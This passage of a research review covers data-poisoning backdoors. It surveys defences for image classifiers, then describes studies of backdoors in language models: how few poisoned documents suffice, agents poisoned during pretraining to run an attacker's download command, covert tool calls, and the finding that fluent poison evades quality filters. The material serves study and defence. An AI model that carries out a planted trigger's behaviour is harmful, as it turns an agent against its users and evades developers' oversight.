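This divides the data into groups, but doesn't show which are poisoned. Jin and colleagues therefore train a model on each group and have it vote for every group in which it classifies more than half of the samples correctly. Larger groups have more votes, and the owner keeps the groups that win a majority. The method needs most of the data to be clean. Like Li and colleagues' method, it uses low loss to find samples that belong together, but it doesn't use low loss alone as evidence that a sample is poisoned.

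In tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, Jin and colleagues' method reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 cases. But they require that the trigger have no effect on a model trained only on clean data, which excludes natural backdoors by definition. They also assume that training on poisoned samples doesn't help a network classify clean ones, which can fail for correct-label attacks. For example, training on a correctly labeled bird image with a mark in the corner may help a network recognize other birds.

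### The strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as any property that an input either has, φ(x) = 1, or lacks, φ(x) = 0. The feature's support is the set of training samples that have it. A trigger's support includes all the poisoned samples that contain it.

The output function g(k) measures how well a model does on samples with the feature after training on k other samples with it:

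g(k) = average of f(z; S′), over samples z in the support and random training subsets S′ that contain exactly k samples with the feature but not z itself

Here f is again the classification margin. The strength of the feature at k is the effect of adding one more sample:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

In the spam example, the margins might be as follows for the heron sentence and for the word "Tuesday".

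| Other emails with the feature, k | g(k), heron sentence | g(k), "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 21 | −0.8 | 3.0 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 81 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

With no other heron emails in training, the filter classifies a heron advertisement as spam, so the label "legitimate" has a margin of −4. At k = 20, one more heron email raises the margin by 0.2, so the strength is 0.2. The filter classifies emails with "Tuesday" correctly because of their other words, so adding more of them doesn't change the margin and the strength is zero.

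Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by what a successful attack has to achieve. g must be low without poisoned samples, or the model would already have a backdoor, and high with all of them, so the strength must be substantial somewhere in between. In the example, g rises by 9 over 80 emails, an average of about 0.11 per email. However, their method measures strength at only one value of k, and the table shows that a feature can be strong at k = 20 and have no strength at k = 80.

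The assumption also fails if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. The owner might see a reason to, because the attacker knows the planted trigger and can use it even if the dataset contains a stronger one.

### Finding samples that support one another

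An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate its strength directly. But data attribution, which estimates how much each training sample contributes to a prediction, can reveal groups of samples that strongly affect one another.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, had already used attribution to find poisoned samples. They reasoned that if a few samples are enough to change a prediction, each must have a large influence on it. Their method starts with the test inputs the owner is worried about and looks for those whose predictions depend on an unusual number of highly influential training samples. It needs no clean data.

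Common influence estimates compare the gradient of a training sample with that of the test input. As in Sever, this hides poisoned samples that the network has already learned, because their gradients are tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the effect of gradient length by using the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

influence of z on a prediction = Σ η_t · cos(gradient of z at t, gradient of the test input at t)

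The sum runs over several points t during training, and η_t is proportional to the learning rate at each point. Two samples that push the network in the same direction get a high value even if both pushes are small.

In one experiment, researchers added 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The trained network classified every new zero as an airplane, but none of the usual influence estimates consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential training samples for such a prediction. Rescaling the gradients in these estimates increased the area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25.

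Khaddaj and colleagues measure effects more directly, by training a very large number of networks on random subsets of the data. For each sample z, they then find weights that predict its margin from the samples in the subset S′:

f(z; S′) ≈ Σ w(z, i), summed over the samples i in S′

This is called a datamodel. The weight w(z, i) estimates how much including sample i in training raises the margin of z. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if datamodels are accurate, then for the samples z with a given feature,

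strength ≈ average of w(z, i) over samples i with the feature − average of w(z, i) over samples i without it

The second average appears because all the subsets are the same size, so one more sample with the feature means one fewer without it.

We can now find the strongest feature by searching for a group of samples with large weights on one another. Suppose A and B are heron advertisements and C and D are ordinary emails. Each row shows how much each of the other emails affects one email's margin.

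| Margin of | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.28 | – | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.01 | – | 0.03 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | – |

The weights within the pair A and B add up to 0.58, compared with 0.05 for C and D and −0.02 for A and C. Searching for the pair with the largest total therefore finds the two poisoned emails without using their wording or representations. If the strongest-feature assumption holds and the datamodels are accurate enough, the group of the right size with the largest total contains exactly the samples with the trigger.

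For a full dataset, the exact search is NP-hard, and the owner doesn't know the size of the group. Khaddaj and colleagues start with a random group and repeatedly swap a member for a non-member, choosing the swap that most increases the total, until no swap increases it. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. An image's score rises each time it ends up in the final group, and rises more when the group is small. They usually remove the 10% of images with the highest scores.

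### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their method on eight attacks. For each attack they trained 100,000 small networks, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. The table shows attack success rates after different defences, where A and B are two triggers. In the last two attacks, the attacker marked images of the target class without making them harder to recognize.

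| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Tran et al. | SPECTRE | Jin et al. | Khaddaj et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, A | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong label, A | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong label, B | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong label, B | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct label, altered images | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
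| Correct label, altered images | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct label, mark only | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Correct label, mark only | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The poisoning rates for wrong-label attacks are shares of the whole training set, while those for correct-label attacks are probably shares of the target class. If a 10% rate referred to the whole set, every image in the target class would be poisoned. Removing them all would then have cut accuracy by about ten points, but accuracy did not fall that much.

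Jin and colleagues' method left attack success up to 1.6 points lower in the first six attacks. These differences hardly matter, because the networks misclassify about 14% of clean images, and those errors alone would give an attack success rate of about 1.5% if they were spread evenly across the wrong classes. But the method kept clean accuracy 1.1 to 2.5 points higher in all eight attacks, and it doesn't require 100,000 networks.

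Khaddaj and colleagues' method did clearly better only when the attacker added a mark to otherwise unchanged images. One would expect incompatibility to fail in that case, because a network still learns about birds from a marked but otherwise ordinary image of a bird. Adversarially altered birds are harder to recognize, so for the network they probably have less in common with clean ones.

The representation-based methods did much worse than in their designers' own tests. SPECTRE, for example, had almost no effect on the first attack. Hayase and colleagues had marked images from a single class, while Khaddaj and colleagues appear, from their description, to have marked images from many classes. Such images may form a less coherent group in the representation. The networks also differed. The comparison therefore shows that the older methods depend on details of the attack and the training,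 but it does not show how the methods would rank in general.

Before searching for the poisoned images, Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of them to check the strongest-feature assumption. They estimated how strongly the trigger affected each training image and ranked the images by that estimate. In seven of the eight attacks, a random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, which used trigger A at a poisoning rate of 5%, the figure was only 60.9%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

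The attack had saturated. A random half of a training set with 2,500 poisoned images contains about 1,250 of them, and the network learned the backdoor so well from these that one more made no difference, so the strength was close to zero, as for the heron sentence at k = 80. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random subsets of 30%, each had about 750 poisoned images, additional ones mattered again, and the figure rose to 99.3%. An owner without a list of the poisoned images couldn't make this check and might have to try several subset sizes, each taking a day of computing.

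The search was less accurate than one might infer from these figures. Its scores ranked a poisoned image above a clean one between 74% and 96% of the time. Removing 10% of the images, or 20% in the saturated case, still stopped the attacks, but it also reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points because most of the removed images were clean.

All eight attacks used small artificial marks, so the experiments don't show whether the method would find the cats in hats. Even in a clean dataset, the method would remove images with some strong natural feature, which might be rare but useful.

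### Giving the defender trusted samples

Some recent defences use more information than the suspect dataset provides. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert has verified a few training images as clean or poisoned. Its CIFAR-10 experiments usually use 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

They compute representations with a network trained on a separate dataset, so the poisoned images can't affect them. Each remaining image gets a score between 0 and 1:

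score(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) over verified poisoned images j / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) over all verified images j

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two representations, and τ determines how much extra weight the closest images get. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean images. Its score is 0.95 if its similarity to both poisoned images is 0.9, and 0.27 if that similarity is 0.6. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5.

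Han and colleagues tested four correct-label backdoor attacks that poisoned 10% of the target class, or 1% of the whole training set. SAGE reduced attack success from about 90–94% to between 13% and 46%, while clean accuracy stayed at 93% or above. SPECTRE left attack success between 12% and 90%. One competing method reduced it to at most 10%, but clean accuracy fell to around 50%.

With two verified poisoned images, the defender knows where some of the samples came from, which, according to the indistinguishability argument, can't be learned from the dataset alone. Verified images may be difficult to get. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with correct labels and slight alterations. The defense also works only if the other poisoned images resemble the verified ones, so an attacker could try to make them more varied, though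 this might weaken the backdoor.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, don't need any known poisoned images, but they do need a set of clean ones, usually 100. They assume that a trigger keeps a network's prediction stable when they add random noise to an image. After briefly training a network on the suspect data, they measure the largest change in any label's probability, averaged over several noisy copies:

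Δ(x) = average over noise e of max over labels y of |p_y(x) − p_y(x + e)|

If noise lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.99 to 0.97 for a poisoned image, and no other label's probability changes more, Δ is 0.02. For a clean image of a bird, the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.40, which gives a Δ of 0.5. The method uses clean images to set the threshold. With 100 clean images and a chosen error rate of 5%, it flags every training image whose Δ is no higher than the sixth lowest Δ among the clean images.

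The method should flag at most about 6% of the clean training images if they behave like the 100 trusted ones. In ten attacks on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was twice the size of the others, it found 87% to 97% of the poisoned images but also flagged 3% to 25% of the clean ones. One possible reason the rate went above 6% is that the network had trained on the images being checked but not on the trusted ones, so its predictions for the training images may have been more stable. Clean photographs with a strong natural feature could also keep their labels under noise.

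Lin and colleagues designed their method mainly for data in which some classes are much larger than others, such as medical data with few cases of disease. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, their method found 52% to 100% of the poisoned images. At that imbalance, Tran and colleagues' test found 30% of the images with a simple patch, down from 56% when the largest class was only twice as large. Small classes give unreliable estimates of what is normal for a class. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each image by its own response to noise.

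They also tested the method against an attacker who knows about the defence, uses a weaker trigger and compensates by poisoning 10% of the data. The method still found 99.7% of the poisoned images when the classes were equal in size, but 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

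## Poisoned documents in language model training

A defender can't retrain a language model thousands of times to find poisoned text. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image networks in about a day on 16 graphics processors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, needed four and a half days on 16 newer processors to pretrain one language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Reading all the training text is also impractical. A mid-sized model may learn from 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which would take one person about 1,500 years to read at 250 words a minute without breaks.

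### Documents instead of labeled images

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Developers pretrain it on a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. Each token serves as the label for the text before it, so the model has a loss on every token. Nobody assigns these labels, and a token can't be false in the way that "deer" is false for a picture of a truck, so the distinction between wrong-label and correct-label attacks doesn't apply. A poisoned document links the trigger to the attacker's target output.

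The target output can be any text, or an action if the model works as an agent, meaning that a program carries out the commands it writes. Researchers therefore have to define success for each attack.

After pretraining, developers post-train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They usually choose the post-training data themselves, so an attacker who can only put text on the web has to plant the backdoor during pretraining and hope that it survives post-training.

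Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could get text into a pretraining corpus through public discussion pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed misleading or meaningless text to the programs that collect training data. They found output from these tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one page of it in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset. This output took the route that a backdoor attacker would need, although the tools don't plant backdoors.

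### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends on the size of the model and its corpus. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, with three random seeds for each number, which made 72 models in all.

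The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/50, the text has a perplexity of 50. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose because its tokens are hard to predict. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the increase at which they judged the text to be noticeably degraded.

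With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The exact threshold therefore makes little difference to the result. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

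For the 600-million-parameter model, which learned from about 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so they could not determine exactly how many each model required. But for every model, 100 were too few and 250 were enough, so the number required can't have differed between models by more than a factor of 2.5. If it had been a fixed share of the corpus, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest.

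They then tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through pretraining. They varied the poisoning rate of the new training data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even when some had seen far more clean text. In another test, they started from copies that had completed about a quarter, half and nearly all of pretraining. All three learned the backdoor after about four entirely poisoned batches of 1,024 samples each, or about 4,000 samples in total. The number of poisoned samples needed depends on the attack and on how the samples are distributed, but it may not depend on the amount of clean data.

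### Fine-tuning and similar triggers

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger phrase. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples required. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The success rate rose above 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

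The learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of samples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. For the effect of dataset size, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples:

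attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the required number of poisoned samples by only about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

A model with a high attack success rate might be responding to any odd phrase rather than to the intended trigger, so Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Their "near-trigger accuracy" is the share of these inputs on which the model behaves normally. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 samples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused 93% of requests that contained a similar phrase and all requests that contained neither. A developer who tried a few odd phrases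 at random would probably not find this backdoor.

Adding clean data at the end of training had a different effect from mixing it in. When the Pythia models went on to train only on clean text, the success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned samples had been arranged. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on the poisoned samples and then on 100,000 clean ones reduced the success rate almost to zero. Training directly against the behavior worked much faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English substantially weakened the backdoor. But Souly and colleagues knew that the backdoor involved switching to German, whereas an ordinary developer would not know which behavior to train against.

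*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar pattern for a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, the backdoor often reached a 90% success rate with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples, but never with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so this is a weaker test of dilution.

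### Why dilution has so little effect

These results are surprising if one reasons from the poisoned fraction ε. When estimating a mean under bounded covariance, the worst-case error is of order σ√ε. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked equally well in their largest and smallest models, although the poisoned fraction was about 22 times smaller for the largest. By this measure, the attacker should have been able to do only about a fifth as much damage to the largest model as to the smallest.

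A likely reason is that clean documents without the trigger don't contradict the poisoned ones, so the model can fit both. Manoj and Blum's theory gives the same explanation for classifiers.

The mechanics of training support the same conclusion. Suppose each batch contains 1,000 documents and the corpus contains 250 poisoned ones, nearly all in different batches. Each poisoned document contributes to one training step and makes up a thousandth of that batch. Ten times as much clean text would put these steps ten times as far apart, but would not change each poisoned document's share of its batch. The clean text can still make the model forget some of what it learned from the poisoned documents, as the experiments with further clean training show. Dilution therefore probably has an effect too small to see in these experiments.

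Souly and colleagues hypothesize that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would compensate for their larger corpora. This can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor was also about equally effective when they gave the same model four times as much clean text in pretraining, or a hundred times as much in fine-tuning. They also hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned data. This would explain why they needed more poisoned samples when they put many in each batch, since the same number of samples was then spread over fewer steps.

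Seddik and Seddik developed their small mathematical model partly to explain this result. In their model, a 22-fold fall in the poisoned fraction would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong if the network learns a feature aligned with the trigger, compared with 4.7 times for a linear classifier. Feature learning would thus make dilution a much smaller obstacle but would not remove it. The theory explains only part of what Souly and colleagues found, because they used the same trigger at every size. It is also unclear how to measure the strength of a phrase.

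### A backdoor that makes an agent act

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues mostly measured it before any post-training. Hu and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the attacker poisons only the pretraining data and wants the finished agent to run a harmful command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, using three stages of post-training on clean data: imitating good answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

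They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on a particular company's computers, so users might set off the backdoor themselves. The table shows results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts |
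|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An attack on a request counts as successful here if the agent writes the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Success rates for a single attempt are much lower. At 4 billion parameters, they are 50.9% for the ordinary trigger and 1.8% for the rare one.

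The two measures together show that the rare trigger works on only a few requests. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on about a tenth of the requests, where roughly one attempt in six succeeds. On the remaining requests, the agent never wrote the command in 32 attempts.

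The difference between the triggers may be partly due to the tasks in which they were tested. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary trigger in requests to set up software, and the rare string in unrelated tasks such as checking log files. A command that downloads and runs a program is a more natural response to a setup request than to these other tasks. However, models pretrained without poisoned documents never wrote the attacker's command in either case.

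Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. This is consistent with the rapid removal that Souly and colleagues saw, because their post-training examples directly opposed the backdoor, while ordinary post-training includes few such examples.

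On clean inputs, the poisoned agents behaved like unpoisoned ones. They never wrote the harmful command in a standard test of 300 ordinary requests. When the trigger was removed from the rare-trigger tasks, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Before post-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. These controls are less informative about the ordinary trigger, because none of them tests how the agents respond to setup requests with similar file paths.

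### How far a fixed number holds

A poisoning rate of 0.1% means 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' successful attacks. Hu and colleagues also tried far fewer documents. With 250, the success rate after post-training was 0% for every model and trigger they tested. With 2,500, it was also 0% for the ordinary trigger, which they tested at that number only on the two smaller models. The results for the rare trigger with more than 250 documents were irregular:

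| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share predicts these success rates. Each row comes from a single training run, and runs could differ a lot. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the three runs of the largest model gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

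The failure with 250 documents doesn't refute Souly and colleagues' finding. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much text. But 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, still produced only a very weak backdoor, even though this was slightly more text than Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues' target behavior was also more complex, which Souly and colleagues list as an open question, and it had to survive post-training. The evidence supports the claim that adding clean data does little to protect a model from a given attack, but 250 documents isn't a general threshold.

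### Random tokens and ordinary prose

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained long runs of random tokens, which makes them outliers in loss under almost any language model. If a program picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, no model can achieve an average loss below ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2 on them. On ordinary prose, the average might be 2 or 3. A model can learn that random tokens follow the trigger, but it can't predict which ones, so its loss on them stays high even after it learns the backdoor. By contrast, the loss on poisoned images often falls once a network has learned the trigger.

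A simple filter would therefore probably have caught these documents, although Souly and colleagues didn't test one and leave filtering to future work. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), which used similarly unnatural text to poison pretraining data, a standard program for rating text quality classified every poisoned sample as low quality.

Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical prose. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% for documents in prose and 3.2% for documents with a conspicuous format. Hu and colleagues argue that prose documents leave little for a filter to detect, particularly when the trigger is ordinary too, but they didn't run a filter.

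Tests of other poisoned text support their argument. Zhang and colleagues took three published sets of poisoned samples, including film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, and ran them through the filters that developers use to build pretraining datasets. The poisoned samples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. The rare word lowered the pass rate by 3.4 points, entirely because of a perplexity filter that the published filtering procedures don't include. These procedures mainly check whether a text is well formed, so a fluent document with harmful content can pass. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences that inspect or rewrite fine-tuning data, including some designed with full knowledge of the attack.

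A document that looks normal by itself may still belong to an unusual group. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents all promote the same command, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1% there were about 500,000 of them. A defender could search for text that recurs across otherwise unrelated documents, much as Li and colleagues' image caption filter searches for repeated phrases. Such a search would raise false alarms because legitimate commands also recur across the web, and it would have fewer repetitions to detect if there were only 250 poisoned documents.

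False alarms are a serious problem only if people have to check them. Suppose a corpus has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter flags 0.1% of the clean ones. Nobody would want to read the roughly 260,000 flagged documents, but the developer could delete them all and lose only about 0.1% of the corpus.

Filters may not always need to find nearly all the poisoned documents, although Hu and colleagues say they would. In one of their runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, the success rate was 20.0% with the full set of poisoned documents and 0.8% with a tenth as many, so a filter that missed one document in ten would have removed most of this backdoor. A filter has to remove a larger share if the attacker supplies many more documents than the attack needs. Against 2,500 of Souly and colleagues' documents, it would have to remove more than 90% to leave fewer than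 250, and 96% to leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed.

### When the training data are gone

People who use an open model usually can't inspect its training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether a defender could find a backdoor's trigger from the model alone. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests. The defender has no training data or clean version of the model, and can't be sure the model has a backdoor.

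The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But they had included the trigger among the candidates and tried each candidate in the position used in training. A defender could be sure of including a single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token triggers, far too many to try.

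Methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Like natural backdoors in image classifiers, jailbreaks can produce the unwanted behavior even though nobody planted them. They also interfered with the simpler method, which ranked the planted trigger only 345th in one model because that model was so easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious in itself, and a user might reject it without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

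To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's parameters and the behavior. Let B be a number computed from the model's representation that shows how strongly it tends to refuse, θ the parameters and x the input. They compute

σ₁ = largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and divide its value with a candidate token by its value without one. Planted triggers tended to reduce σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false ones and nearly none of the triggers. However, the description of the method gives a cutoff of 0.70, so the reported separation may depend partly on a cutoff chosen after seeing the results.

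Backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to ten points. Hughes and colleagues measured the shift against a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. In one attack, the model wrote negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up. Searching through tokens can't find such a trigger unless the defender already suspects who the target is. But a broad trigger can also give a defender more chances to notice it. For example, a backdoor planted with phrases for one US president also responded to the names of two others.

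No method found every backdoor. Most of the models were fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned, and Hughes and colleagues didn't test backdoors planted by a few hundred documents in pretraining. Those backdoors may leave different traces in a model.
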